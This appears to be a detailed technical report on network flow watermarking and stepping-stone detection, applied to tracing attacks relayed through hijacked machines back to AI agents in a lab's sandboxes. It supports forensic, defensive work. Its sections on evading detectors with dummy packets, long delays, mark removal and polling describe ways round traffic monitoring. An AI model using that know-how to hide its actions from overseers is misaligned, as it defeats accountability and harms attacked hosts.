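These marks are blind, so the detector needs the shared secret but no record of the original flow. *Multi-Flow Attacks Against Network Flow Watermarks* (Kiyavash, Houmansadr and Borisov, 2012) points out that this saves a great deal of work. With 40 incoming and 25 outgoing flows, the university would have to compare 1,000 pairs passively, whereas with a blind mark it would only have to mark the 40 incoming flows and check the 25 outgoing ones.

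The drawback is that the added delays must be large, because a blind detector can't separate a small mark from the natural variation in the traffic. *RAINBOW* (Houmansadr, Kiyavash and Borisov, 2009) removes that variation by storing each flow's original delays between packets before marking it. The marker then lengthens or shortens each delay by a small amount *a*, following a secret random pattern. It holds back the whole flow slightly at the start so that it has room to shorten delays later. The detector subtracts the stored delays from the ones it observes and measures how closely the remainder follows the secret pattern. If the flows are linked, the remainder contains only the mark and the jitter.

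When the detector's threshold makes false positives and missed links equally likely, the analysis puts the rate of each at

½ exp(−γ√(2n) / 2)

where n is the number of packets and γ is the size of the mark divided by the standard deviation of the jitter. With a 10-millisecond mark and 10 milliseconds of jitter, γ is 1. The error rate is then about 4 in 10,000 after 100 packets and 4 in 10 million after 400. A 5-millisecond mark again needs four times as many packets for the same error rate.

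Houmansadr and colleagues tested RAINBOW by replaying recorded SSH timings between machines on PlanetLab, a research network spread across the internet. They estimated that with 10-millisecond marks, fewer than 400 packets, or about three minutes of a typical session, would give an error rate of one in a million. They extrapolated that rate from a curve fitted to 100 flows, too few to measure such rare errors directly. A version that discards unmatched packets still worked when 10 per cent of packets were missing and another 10 per cent were extra, though it had to observe the traffic for longer.

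A non-blind detector, like a passive one, has to compare every pair, so it is worth using only if it makes fewer errors. In *Non-blind watermarking of network flows* (2012), the same researchers compared the two on recorded internet traffic, with simulated marks and measured network delays. The table gives their results for SSH, with 10,000 pairs in each test.

| Packets | False positives, passive | False positives, marked | Missed links, 10 ms mark | Missed links, 15 ms mark |
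|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10.3% | 0.24% | 2.9% | 0.18% |
| 50 | 8.8% | 0.01% | 1.0% | 0 |
| 100 | 8.6% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | 9.0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The passive detector missed almost no links, but its false positive rate barely improved with more packets. Part of the gap probably comes from its assumption that packets arrive independently at a steady average rate, which describes SSH poorly. Elices and Pérez-González's passive detector used a curve fitted to SSH delays and did far better in simulation with only six packets.

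The stronger reason to mark traffic is that separate flows can look alike. When the researchers compared different people's visits to the same website, the passive detector wrongly linked every pair of visits to yahoo.com after 50 packets. The marked version produced no false positives on any of the eight websites tested. Hundreds of runs of one agent on the same task might also produce similar traffic, and giving each run its own random mark would help to tell them apart.

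### When the flow contains dummy packets

An extra packet shifts the numbering of later packets, so a detector that looks for a bit between packets 57 and 58 may examine the wrong pair. Peng and colleagues found that the basic scheme's detection rate fell to nearly zero once a flow contained dummy packets. Their remedy assumes that every real packet arrives, in order and within a known maximum delay. For each packet in the marked flow, the detector lists every packet in the suspect flow that could match it. It then looks for the combination of candidates whose delays produce the mark closest to the original. This detector is no longer blind, because it needs the marked flow's packet times.

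Trying every combination takes too long. Greedy, a fast method, picks the candidate that best suits each bit, even if the resulting packets are out of order. Greedy+ starts from those choices, restores the order, and then adjusts the packets chosen for the wrong bits. Greedy* searches more combinations but often reaches its computing limit.

The researchers tested these methods on 91 recorded SSH and Telnet sessions with random delays of up to seven seconds. Greedy found every linked pair, but its false positive rate rose to about 50 per cent. At the university, that would mean wrongly flagging about 495 of the 990 unlinked pairs. Greedy+ found more than 40 per cent of linked pairs when there were no dummy packets and nearly all of them when there were two or more dummy packets a second. The dummy packets gave it more candidates to choose from, which made the mark easier to find in linked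 flows but also in unrelated ones, so false positives rose too. Greedy+ still produced fewer false positives than the best passive method of the time, and Peng and colleagues judged it the best compromise. Mathews and colleagues observe that few watermarking schemes deal with deliberate noise.

### Marks that others notice or remove

Other designers made marks sturdier by delaying whole groups of packets. One scheme divides a flow into half-second intervals and delays the packets in secretly chosen intervals by up to 350 milliseconds. It doesn't depend on counting packets, so it still works when relays merge or split them. But Kiyavash and colleagues found that an observer with about ten marked flows could detect interval marks, recover their secret settings and remove them with little effort. Giving each flow a different message only doubled the number of flows the observer needed.

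One proposal is to use several keys, so that different flows carry marks in different intervals. As the number of keys grows, the detector's work grows in proportion, while the observer's grows faster than exponentially. The false positive rate also rises, because the detector has to try every key on every flow.

RAINBOW argues that a mark probably can't be both invisible and hard to remove. The mark can add only a few milliseconds of delay if it is to stay hidden among ordinary jitter, and an intruder willing to slow the session by half a second can obscure it. RAINBOW favours invisibility because intruders who can't tell whether anyone is tracing them are less likely to accept the drawbacks of countermeasures. Standard statistical tests did not distinguish its marked SSH flows from unmarked ones. An observer who knew a flow's original timing had a better chance of detecting the mark, but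 that chance fell as the mark got smaller.

*A Queueing-Stability Criterion for Causal IPD-QIM Network Flow Watermarking* (Cao, Cheng and Liu, 2026) describes a recent system that uses a neural network to erase marks while trying not to disrupt the connection. *An efficient hexadecimal network flow watermark method for tracking attack traffic* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2023) notes that attacks now take less time and fewer packets, which leaves defenders less traffic to mark. It uses a denser code to shorten the mark.

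Cao and colleagues ask how large a mark a connection can carry if the marker rounds the delay before every packet. Each rounding can hold a packet back, and if these holds add up faster than the natural gaps in the traffic can absorb them, the queue grows without limit. Cao and colleagues prove that the queue stays stable if Δ, the distance between neighbouring delays that stand for the same bit (800 milliseconds in the earlier example), is less than four times the average gap between packets. A burst of fast traffic causes no lasting delay as long as slower periods let the queue drain.

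Jitter sets a lower limit on Δ, which should be at least 10.3 times the standard deviation of the jitter to keep errors below 1 per cent per bit. For a session that averages five packets a second, Δ must also stay below 800 milliseconds, so no setting satisfies both limits once jitter exceeds about 78 milliseconds. During a file transfer with 5 milliseconds between packets, even 2 milliseconds of jitter is too much. Results from simulations and four recorded traffic traces matched the stability rule.

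### Who could place a mark

The victim can mark its replies so that the mark travels back towards the intruder. *Invisible Flow Watermarks for Channels with Dependent Substitution, Deletion, and Bursty Insertion Errors* (2013) describes this arrangement. If the hospital marked its replies to the university by delaying them, a detector at the university's border could find the mark on traffic going to the shop. A detector at the lab could link the hospital's session to the lab directly, without records from either relay. But the hospital would have to notice the attack while it was under way, and the lab would have to check its incoming traffic or at least record packet times.

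A relay's owner can act without the victim. Kiyavash and colleagues describe an organisation that marks every incoming flow at its border and checks every outgoing one for the mark. At the university, this would link the incoming connection from the shop to the outgoing connection to the hospital, which is one step of the chain. The marking would also delay the traffic of everyone who connects to the university for ordinary reasons.

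A lab could mark all traffic leaving its sandboxes. This is a proposal, and the nearest published parallel is Cao and colleagues' account of a network operator that marks outgoing flows at its own boundary. The marks would be in place before anyone suspected an attack. If the hospital had recorded packet times, it could send them to the lab, which could search for its marks without revealing the secret. A match would link the hospital's session to the lab, and also to a specific run if each run had its own mark. Eleven bits are enough to number the roughly 1,200 agents in the July 2026 case, though error correction would require more.

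The lab would have to place the marks outside the sandbox, where the agent couldn't alter them. The lab's agents would produce far more than ten marked flows, so interval marks under a single key would be a poor choice. Small RAINBOW-style delays would be harder to notice, but larger delays would easily hide them. Neither kind of mark would survive a store-and-forward relay. If an agent left a script running on the university's workstation, the script's traffic would carry no mark.

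A lab can mark only traffic that crosses its own network. Most tool calls by customers' agents run on the customers' machines, so the customer, or the company that rents out the sandbox, would have to mark that traffic.

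## Judging a match: false alarms, rare events and long chains

At its strictest tested setting, ESPRESSO finds 71 per cent of linked SSH pairs at the network boundary and wrongly flags one unlinked pair in 100,000. Before acting on a flagged pair, the university's staff would want to know the probability that it is really linked. That probability depends on both of these rates and on the base rate, which is the share of all compared pairs that are linked.

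### From a score to a probability

Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, is easiest to use here in the form of odds:

odds after a match = odds before it × (true positive rate / false positive rate)

For ESPRESSO on SSH, the ratio in brackets is 0.710 / 0.00001, or 71,000. Mathews and colleagues imagine a network gateway that observes a million pairs of connections an hour, ten of them linked. Before any match, the odds that a given pair is linked are about 1 to 100,000. A match multiplies those odds by 71,000, which gives 0.71 to 1, or a probability of about 42 per cent. Counting alarms gives the same answer, because in an average hour the detector raises about 7 true alarms and 10 false ones.

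With a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the gateway would produce about 10,000 false alarms an hour. Even if the detector found all ten links, only one alarm in a thousand would be genuine. The table applies ESPRESSO's measured boundary rates to the same gateway.

| False positive rate | False alarms an hour | True alarms, SSH | Share genuine, SSH | True alarms, mixed protocols | Share genuine, mixed protocols |
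|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 1.0% | 7.5 | 0.7% |
| 0.0001 | 100 | 9.6 | 8.8% | 4.6 | 4.4% |
| 0.00001 | 10 | 7.1 | 42% | 1.7 | 15% |

The paper's discussion mistakenly gives the single-host rate as the boundary rate. With that rate, the last figure for mixed protocols would be 44 per cent instead of 15. The discussion also describes detection of ICMP chains as perfect at this threshold, but the boundary table lists 0.714.

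Improving the true positive rate helps less than one might expect. A detector that found all ten links would still raise ten false alarms an hour at the strictest setting, so half its alarms would be wrong. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes the same point about intrusion detectors in general, using the example of a small office whose computers log a million records a day, 20 of them caused by intrusions. At a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, 66 per cent of alarms are correct if the detector catches every intrusive record, and 58 per cent are correct if it catches 70 per cent of them. If the false positive rate rises to 1 in 1,000, only about 2 per cent of alarms are correct, even if the detector catches every intrusive record. Axelsson expected a security officer to learn to ignore such alarms.

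False alarms can create far more work than analysts could handle. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, considered a network that received 2.5 terabytes a day, or about 120 million packets an hour. A detector that wrongly flags 0.37 per cent of those packets raises about 443,000 false alarms an hour. If an analyst can check 12 an hour, every shift needs nearly 37,000 analysts. Detectors that judge whole connections raise far fewer alarms, as Erbacher acknowledges. At the same checking rate, the gateway's 17 alarms at ESPRESSO's strictest setting would occupy one or two analysts, while the 1,010 alarms at a false positive rate of 0.001 would occupy 84.

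Published error rates are easy to misread for the same reason. A detector that never flagged anything would classify 99.999 per cent of the gateway's pairs correctly, so accuracy is useless as a measure. Erbacher also found that researchers use "false alarm rate" for several quantities, including the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm and the share of alarms that are false. For SSH at the strictest setting, the first is 0.001 per cent and the second is 58 per cent.

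*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends reporting precision, the share of flagged cases that are genuine, alongside the true positive rate. It also warns that precision is misleading if the test data contain too many genuine cases. A detector with a 1 per cent false positive rate could reach a precision of 99 per cent on a test set split equally between linked and unlinked pairs, but its precision at the gateway would be 0.1 per cent.

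The 42 per cent figure is uncertain. If each of the 1,000 test chains supplied one flow to each side of the comparison, there were about a million unlinked pairs, so a false positive rate of 0.00001 means about ten false positives. With so few, the true rate could be half as high or nearly twice as high, and the share of alarms that are genuine could be from about 28 to 60 per cent. This range accounts only for chance variation within simulated attack traffic. The error rate on ordinary traffic is unknown.

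Some detectors produce the multiplier directly. The likelihood ratio Λ of Elices and Pérez-González came to 24 billion for the three long delays in the earlier example, which would turn the gateway's odds into about 240,000 to 1. But that ratio is right only if jitter and ordinary delays follow the assumed curves, and small errors in those curves matter most for the rare values that produce such large ratios. ESPRESSO's score is not a likelihood ratio, so an analyst has to use the error rates measured at a threshold. Those rates are averages over all pairs that score above the threshold, so a pair that barely passes is less likely to be linked than they suggest, and a pair with a very high score is more likely.

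### Fewer candidates

The base rate depends on how the investigator sets up the search. Doubling the flows on both sides quadruples the pairs but at best doubles the links, so the base rate falls by at least half. Narrowing the search raises the base rate.

Suppose the hospital knows which connection carried the attack, and the lab's egress log lists 1,000 connections that were open at the time, one of which began the chain. The detector and the traffic are the same, but there are now 1,000 candidate pairs instead of a million. At the strictest setting for SSH, the investigators can expect 0.71 true matches and 0.01 false ones, so a match is right about 99 per cent of the time. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, they could expect ten false matches, and a match would be right at most 9 per cent of the time.

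This is why a lab's own connection records are so valuable. They provide the short list, and without them the hospital would have to search everyone's traffic for its attacker.

The 99 per cent figure assumes that the right connection is on the list. *RECTor* (2025), another study of flow correlation on Tor, distinguishes the ideal case, in which every entering flow has a counterpart among the leaving flows, from the realistic case, in which many have none. A lab that had nothing to do with the attack is an extreme example of the realistic case, and would still have about a 1 per cent chance of finding a false match among its 1,000 connections. If 100 labs with 1,000 connections each were equally likely to be the source, a match at any one of them would be right only about 42 per cent of the time, as at the gateway. Investigators should also avoid simply picking the highest-scoring candidate,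 because some candidate will score highest even if the right connection is not on the list.

The candidates may also resemble one another more than the test traffic did. *RECTor* notes that unmatched flows to the same website, or over the same route through Tor, can look very similar to the true match. If the lab narrows its list to agents working on the same task at the same time, it keeps the connections most likely to be confused. A false positive rate 100 times higher among them would bring the 99 per cent back down to 42 per cent.

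The lab could check this directly by comparing the hospital's flow with connections that its own agents made on other days while doing similar work, none of which can be the source. If 100,000 such comparisons produced no match, the false positive rate for this flow would probably be below 3 in 100,000. Ten matches would put it at around 1 in 10,000, and the lab could recalculate the odds with that figure.

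Failing to find a match is weaker evidence than finding one. ESPRESSO misses 29 per cent of linked SSH pairs at the strictest setting. If the investigators initially put the chance that the attack came from this lab at 50 per cent, finding no match would lower it to about 22 per cent. Searching again with a looser threshold would miss fewer links but produce more false matches.

### Every link in the chain

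A hospital that can't guess which lab to ask has to work backwards through the relays. Each step means finding the incoming connection that fed a known outgoing one, so there are few candidates. The university has 40 incoming flows. With ESPRESSO's single-host results for SSH at a false positive rate of 0.001, it can expect 0.996 true matches and 0.039 false ones, so a match is right about 96 per cent of the time. That false positive rate would be far too high at the gateway.

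Tracing backwards avoids the problem of rare events, but it fails if even one link is missing. Mathews and colleagues tested how often ESPRESSO could find every link in a chain. The table gives the average share of a chain's links that ESPRESSO found and the share of chains in which it found them all.

| False positive rate | SSH, links found | SSH, complete chains | Mixed protocols, links found | Mixed protocols, complete chains |
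|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.993 | 0.992 | 0.842 | 0.758 |
| 0.0001 | 0.983 | 0.980 | 0.310 | 0.220 |
| 0.00001 | 0.947 | 0.938 | 0 | 0 |

The detector found no links at any of these settings in chains made only of DNS tunnels. The link rates here also differ from those in the boundary test, so one set of results can't be used to predict the other. A chain counted as complete if the detector found all its true links, even if it also flagged false ones. An investigator following a real chain would also have to rule out the false links.

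At a false positive rate of 0.0001, the detector completed 22 per cent of mixed chains, which is more than the estimate from multiplying the success rates for their links. Multiplying assumes that a miss at one relay tells you nothing about the next. The average link rate was 0.310, so multiplying gives 0.310 for a chain with one relay, 0.096 for two relays and 0.030 for three. If the three lengths were equally common and each relay contributed one pair, the detector would complete about 14.5 per cent of chains by this method.

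This is probably because misses cluster. A DNS tunnel can spoil the timing for several comparisons in the same chain, while a chain without one may be easy to match. So the detector tends to find all of a chain's links or few of them. The average link rate therefore understates the chance of completing an easy chain and overstates the chance of completing a hard one.

False matches can also cluster, and multiplying their rates then understates the chance of error. Suppose two agents run the same script through the same two relays at the same time. If their sessions look alike at the first relay, they will probably look alike at the second, so the second match adds much less evidence than an independent one would. Multiplying two false-match rates of 0.001 gives a probability of one in a million, which is too low in this case. Investigators get more from a different kind of evidence, such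 as a process record on the relay that shows which program opened the outgoing connection.

Complete reconstruction also requires an observer at every relay, so each extra relay adds an organisation that may not have recorded packet times or may refuse to share them. Wang (2006), in *The loop fallacy and deterministic serialisation in tracing intrusion connections*, shows that when some relays go unobserved, the investigator generally gets only a partial order. The connections within each fragment of the chain are in order, but the investigator doesn't know how all the fragments fit together. Suppose a chain passes through ten relays, and only the third and the seventh kept records. The investigator can pair the incoming and outgoing connections at each of those two relays, but the pairings alone don't show which relay came first. Packet times could show this, since a command reaches the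 earlier relay first, but only if the two relays' clocks agree closely enough.

The hospital and the lab can skip the relays by comparing their own traffic directly. This takes one match instead of several and needs no cooperation from anyone in between. But the traffic has picked up jitter from every relay, and the hospital has to know which lab to ask. A direct match also doesn't identify the relays, so their owners won't learn that someone has hijacked their machines.

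### Estimating a chain's length

An observer who can't reconstruct a chain may still be able to estimate its length, usually from delays in an interactive login. When a user presses a key, the next machine in the chain acknowledges the packet at once, but the character appears on the user's screen only after the last machine has echoed it back. *A research survey in stepping-stone intrusion detection* describes a method by Yung that divides the acknowledgement time by the echo time. If the acknowledgement takes 40 milliseconds and the echo takes 200, the ratio is 0.2, which suggests about five connections of similar speed ahead. A ratio near 1 suggests that the next machine is the last. If the first connection is unusually fast, the method overestimates the chain's length.

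Yang and Wang (2024), in *Explore Utilizing Network Traffic Distribution to Detect Stepping-Stone Intrusion*, compare how much the two times vary instead of how long they are. Each extra connection adds its own irregular delays, so echo times vary more as the chain gets longer. They built a chain of eight connections that ran from their laboratory through seven cloud servers on four continents and back, and sent three series of commands along it ten times each. The ratio of the two standard deviations should rise from each machine to the next toward the victim, but by their count it didn't in 3 of 180 comparisons. The method can tell a longer chain from a shorter one, but Yang and Wang say it can't give the number of connections.

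Both methods work forwards, from a relay towards the victim. The hospital is at the end of the chain and needs to work backwards, which is harder because the intruder's machine doesn't automatically echo anything. *Detecting Stepping-Stone Intruders with Long Connection Chains* (Ding, Hausknecht and colleagues, 2009) uses the user's reactions instead. After a command finishes, its output has to travel back along the whole chain before the user can read it, and the next keystroke has to travel forward again. The gap the victim observes between the output and the next keystroke is therefore one round trip plus the time the user takes to respond. Ding and colleagues estimated the response time from the user's typing speed and subtracted it.

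The researchers recorded 61 sessions by four users, with up to eight relays. A single threshold correctly classified 13 of 15 long chains (six to eight relays) and 13 of 15 short ones (at most two). They chose the threshold using the same sessions, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones. When they compared two sessions, they identified the longer chain about 67 per cent of the time if the chains differed by one relay, and about 84 per cent of the time if they differed by three.

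Ding and colleagues warn that the estimates are invalid if a script enters the commands, and an AI agent raises the same problem. The pause before its next command depends on how long the model takes to produce a tool call, not on typing speed. This delay can be several seconds and can vary widely between calls. Ten relays with 40-millisecond round trips add only 400 milliseconds, which would be hard to distinguish from that variation.

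Mathews and colleagues trained a neural network to predict how many machines in the chain lie in each direction from the observer, using the size, direction and time of each packet. The table gives the share of predictions that were exactly right after rounding.

| Connections in the chain | Towards the attacker | Towards the target |
|---|---|---|
| SSH | 0.950 | 0.890 |
| Plain TCP forwarding | 0.800 | 0.710 |
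| ICMP | 0.925 | 0.963 |
| DNS tunnels | 0.798 | 0.797 |
| Mixed protocols | 0.814 | 0.770 |

They also added length prediction to ESPRESSO itself. That version averaged at most 0.826 on SSH, against 0.920 for the separate network, perhaps because ESPRESSO's 30-millisecond intervals hide some of the fine timing. The two were about equal on mixed chains. The separate network is most useful on DNS tunnels, where it usually predicts the length correctly even though ESPRESSO can't reconstruct any chains.

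These chains had only one to three relays, so the test doesn't show whether the neural network could tell five relays from six. The simulator also put a long-distance delay only between the first two machines and connected the rest as if they shared a local network. A chain that ran through a shop, a university and a hospital would have long-distance delays at every step, and a neural network trained on the simulated pattern might miscount its relays.

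Chain length is worth measuring because it may indicate intent. Administrators often log in through one intermediate machine, but Yang and Wang say few legitimate applications use three or more. Mathews and colleagues regard a chain of five or six connections as a strong sign of evasion. This is plausible, but neither group measured how long legitimate chains are on a real network. The base rate also matters here. Suppose one of a site's 1,000 logins comes through a long chain. At the error rates Ding and colleagues measured, their detector would probably flag that login and about 133 ordinary ones. Raising the threshold eliminated the false alarms in their data, but the detector then caught only 8 of the 15 long chains. Having no false alarms among 15 short chains is also consistent with a true false positive rate as high as 18 per cent.

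Even a correct estimate of the chain's length does not identify the intruder, because it contains no address, account or model name, and two unrelated intruders may each use four relays. It can still help investigators decide whether to keep looking. If the hospital's estimate is three relays and the investigators have found two, the machine they have reached may be another hijacked one.

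## Where timing evidence fails

ESPRESSO and the other detectors work best when every relay passes packets on almost at once. An intruder who controls a relay can make it delay packets or add dummy packets that the next machine discards. Some researchers have worked out in theory how much of a match must survive these changes, and others have measured how much survives in tests.

### If the intruder can delay packets only so long

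In *Multiscale Stepping-Stone Detection* (2002), Donoho, Flesia and colleagues assumed that an intruder working interactively can tolerate only a limited delay. Within that limit, the intruder can scramble the timing over short periods but not long ones. Suppose the university's workstation can hold any packet for up to ten seconds, and the incoming session is busy from 9:00 to 9:20 and then silent until 9:45. The outgoing session must fall silent by ten seconds past 9:20 and stay silent until at least 9:45. Donoho and colleagues used wavelets, a mathematical tool for analysing a signal at several time scales, to separate the slow changes in each flow from the fast ones, and then compared the slow ones. Elices and Pérez-González say that this can link two flows whatever the intruder does within the limit, provided the session is long enough. In their view, its main drawback is the large number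 of packets it needs.

Blum, Song and Venkataraman calculated in 2004 how many packets a detector needs for a given level of confidence. He and Tong (2006), in *Detecting Encrypted Interactive Stepping-Stone Connections*, improved on their result under the same assumptions:

- Every packet that enters the relay leaves it exactly once, at most Δ seconds later.
- The intruder never sends more than p packets in any period of Δ seconds.
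- Packets on unlinked flows arrive independently of one another, at a steady average rate.

The first two assumptions describe someone who reads each command's result before typing the next, and so cannot wait very long or type very fast. Together they mean the relay never holds more than p packets at once, because any packet older than Δ has already left.

He and Tong's detector keeps a running count. It adds one for each incoming packet and subtracts one for each outgoing packet. If the flows are linked, the highest and lowest values of the count never differ by more than p. If they aren't, the count wanders at random and sooner or later exceeds that range. The detector clears a pair as soon as this happens, and flags it if it hasn't happened after n packets. It therefore never misses a linked pair, and the probability that it flags an unlinked one is at most

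(p + 1)ρⁿ / (1 − ρ), where ρ = cos(π / (p + 2))

The detector of Blum, Song and Venkataraman tracks only how far the count is from zero, and restarts in rounds of 2(p + 1)² packets. Each round has at least a 50% chance of clearing an unlinked pair, so it at least halves the probability of a false positive. The table shows the total number of packets across both flows that guarantees a false positive rate of at most 1 in 100,000.

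| p | Blum, Song and Venkataraman | He and Tong |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 850 | 106 |
| 40 | about 57,000 | about 7,500 |
| 400 | about 5.5 million | about 914,000 |

The requirement grows roughly with the square of p, and p grows with the delay. In a session that carries at most two packets a second, p is 4 if the relay can hold packets for up to two seconds, and He and Tong's detector needs about half a minute of traffic at full speed. With a limit of 20 seconds, it needs about half an hour, and with a limit of 200 seconds, more than two and a half days.

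The delay limit is the first of these assumptions to break for an AI agent. A person can hardly work if each reply takes three minutes, but an agent can keep working, only more slowly. Its run may have a deadline, so the limit is not infinite, but it could be hours, and the investigator doesn't know what it is. If the investigator assumes too short a limit, the detector can miss real links, but a safely long limit may require more packets than any real session contains. He and Tong also mention a version that limits the relay's memory instead of the delay. This version suits a patient intruder better, but p then becomes the number of packets the relay can store, and an ordinary disk can store millions.

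The assumption about unlinked traffic also describes SSH poorly. On a scale where 0 is a perfect fit, Elices and Pérez-González measured a misfit of 0.756 for the exponential curve the assumption implies, against 0.149 for their Pareto curve. The guarantee on false alarms may therefore not hold for real sessions. For example, if two unrelated programs each send one packet a second, the detector flags them however long it runs, because their packets alternate and the running count never moves by more than one.

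Dummy packets break the rule that every packet entering the relay also leaves it. A dummy packet on only one of the two flows permanently shifts the running count by one. He and Tong's analysis leaves dummy packets out. With even one, the detector is no longer guaranteed to catch every linked pair, and once one flow has over 2p more dummy packets than the other, the detector is certain to miss a linked pair. The bound therefore gives no protection in a long session, even if only a small share of the packets are dummies.

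*Packet scheduling against stepping-stone attacks with chaff* (He, Venkitasubramaniam and Tong, 2006) proposes that the network randomise when packets leave. The paper shows that an intruder who faces a delay limit then needs a large amount of dummy traffic to escape detection completely, which leaves less room for real commands. However, an organisation using this method has to reschedule everyone's traffic, and the result still depends on the delay limit.

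Long delays also weaken the likelihood ratio Λ. To allow for an intruder's delays, Elices and Pérez-González spread f, the curve that describes jitter, over the whole range the intruder might add. The table applies their formula to the three pauses in the earlier example.

| Longest delay allowed for | Λ for the linked flow | Λ for the unrelated flow |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 billion | 0.03 |
| 1 second | 138 million | 0.17 |
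| 10 seconds | 138,000 | 56,000 |

If the intruder can add a delay of only one second, three long pauses are still strong evidence. If the intruder can add ten seconds, the pauses are no longer evidence, because a delay that long could explain every mismatch in the unrelated flow. Both scores remain high only because the formula assigns a low probability to pauses of several seconds in ordinary traffic. The linked flow still scores 2.4 times higher, but none of that difference comes from how well its pauses match.

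### What interference does to detectors in tests

Designers usually test their detectors on their own private data, so their claims are hard to compare. Clausen, Gibson and Aspinall (2020), in *Evading stepping-stone detection with enough chaff*, rebuilt eight published methods and tested them on the same traffic. They simulated SSH sessions through chains of four relays, with scripted commands and pauses modelled on human behaviour. For ordinary traffic, they used 60,000 pairs of connections from a recording of an internet backbone, 20,000 pairs of direct SSH sessions and 20,000 pairs of video streams. Every connection had more than 1,500 packets, which favours the detectors.

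The table gives the chance that a method scores a randomly chosen relayed connection above a randomly chosen ordinary one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | Undisturbed | Long delays | Many dummy packets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delays between packets (PContext) | 0.998 | 0.638 | 0.639 |
| Neural network comparing two flows (DeepCorr) | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.886 |
| Neural network using round-trip times | 0.938 | 0.613 | 0.615 |
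| Estimated number of round trips | 0.853 | 0.641 | 0.641 |
| Commands and replies that cross in transit | 0.965 | 0.952 | 0.589 |
| Anomaly detector 1 | not tested | 0.997 | 0.782 |
| Anomaly detector 2 | not tested | 0.996 | 0.738 |
| Watermark | 0.9998 | 0.562 | 0.839 |

The watermark was the best method on undisturbed traffic but the worst under long delays. It withstood shorter delays, but not ones as long as its designers had claimed. The delays barely affected DeepCorr, and Clausen and colleagues think neural networks trained on suitable data are the most promising approach to disturbed traffic.

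DeepCorr's 0.886 with dummy packets is less impressive than it looks, because that score averages over every possible threshold, including ones that flag a large share of ordinary traffic. Clausen and colleagues also fixed the false positive rate at 0.4 per cent, which would mean about 4,000 false alarms an hour at the gateway with a million pairs. At that rate, every method struggled once dummy packets outnumbered real ones. Four of the methods came with claims that they could withstand dummy packets, but their designers had tested them only with fewer dummy packets than real ones. Clausen and colleagues could find no obvious reason for that limit.

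The two anomaly detectors look for signs that someone has tampered with a connection's timing, instead of matching flows. They detected the long delays almost perfectly, so an intruder who delays packets to hide a link may draw attention to the relay. Dummy packets were harder to detect because Clausen and colleagues had made them resemble streaming video, and real video caused a large share of these detectors' false alarms. Even a correct alarm shows only that someone is interfering with a connection, not where the commands come from.

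Elices and Pérez-González found that the effect of dummy packets depends on how steady the network is. On their simulated route through Oregon, where jitter is low, dummy packets alone did little to weaken the detector, which could still match outgoing packets to incoming ones. Adding delays made it confuse real packets with dummies. Over Tor, the natural jitter already caused this confusion, so dummy packets weakened the detector considerably even without added delays. Splitting a session across several connections also weakened it, because each connection carried only some of the packets.

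They then combined all three kinds of interference over simulated Tor. With about 250 packets, their passive detector scored 0.983 on the same scale as the table above. Two interval watermarks scored 0.884 and 0.835, and RAINBOW, which wasn't designed to withstand such interference, scored less than 0.6. Marking traffic is therefore not always more robust than passive detection. The added delays were small compared with Tor's own jitter, which helps to explain the passive detector's high score.

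Mathews and colleagues measured the losses by disturbing SSH traffic at the network boundary and testing ESPRESSO at a false positive rate of 0.00001, the kind of low rate an investigator would need. The table also shows what each result would mean at the gateway, where this rate produces ten false alarms an hour.

| Interference | True positive rate | True alarms an hour | Share of alarms genuine |
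|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.710 | 7.1 | 42% |
| Dummy packets only | 0.496 | 5.0 | 33% |
| Dummy packets and delays, mildest result | 0.168 | 1.7 | 14% |
| Dummy packets and delays, middle result | 0.054 | 0.5 | 5% |
| Dummy packets and delays, worst result | 0.004 | 0.04 | 0.4% |

ESPRESSO lost less than a third of its matches when only dummy packets were added, and most of the rest when delays were added too. This is expected, because a delay moves packets out of the 30-millisecond intervals that ESPRESSO compares.

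On the most heavily disturbed traffic, a match would still multiply the odds of a link by 400, but matches would be so rare that failing to find one would be almost no evidence against a link. It would lower the probability that a lab was the source only from 50 to 49.9 per cent. On undisturbed traffic, failing to find a match lowered it from 50 to about 22 per cent. A lab therefore can't clear itself by showing that its traffic doesn't match the victim's unless it can also show that nobody disturbed the traffic on the way.

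The delays in these tests were random and not tailored to the detector. Mathews and colleagues warn that an intruder with a copy of the detector, or a good imitation, could evade it more often, so the losses could be larger than those measured. They suggest combining flow correlation with anomaly detection and other events on the network. For example, a suspicious stream of DNS requests followed by an SSH login from an unexpected address would be stronger evidence than either alone.

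### Commands that wait for collection

Timing evidence can disappear even if nobody tries to hide it. Some relays use polling, where one machine checks another at intervals for anything waiting for it. Suppose the university's workstation polls every five seconds, and commands for it arrive at the times in the earlier example.

| Command arrives (s) | Workstation collects it (s) | Wait (s) |
|---|---|---|
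| 1.20 | 5 | 3.80 |
| 4.75 | 5 | 0.25 |
| 9.10 | 10 | 0.90 |
| 15.32 | 20 | 4.68 |

The first two commands now travel together, and the delays between the others have changed by up to several seconds. Requests go out every five seconds, even when there is nothing to collect, as at 15 seconds. The timing of these packets therefore mostly reflects the polling schedule, which may be identical in someone else's session. The size of each reply still gives some information about the commands.

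ESPRESSO performed poorly on DNS tunnels in tests by Mathews and colleagues, who attribute this to the tunnels' use of polling. The table shows ESPRESSO's true positive rates for chains made only of DNS tunnels.

| False positive rate | One host | Network boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.916 | 0.132 |
| 0.0001 | 0.414 | 0.020 |
| 0.00001 | 0.064 | 0.004 |

At the boundary, ESPRESSO missed 87 per cent of linked pairs even at the loosest of these settings. Its lowest true positive rate, 0.004, equals its worst result on deliberately disturbed SSH traffic. Mathews and colleagues attribute both results to the loss of the original timing, which heavy delays and polling both destroy. The new training loss that helped with mixed chains made little consistent difference here. At a false positive rate of 0.001, it lowered the true positive rate from 0.132 to 0.121 in one comparison and raised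 it from 0.124 to 0.248 in another.

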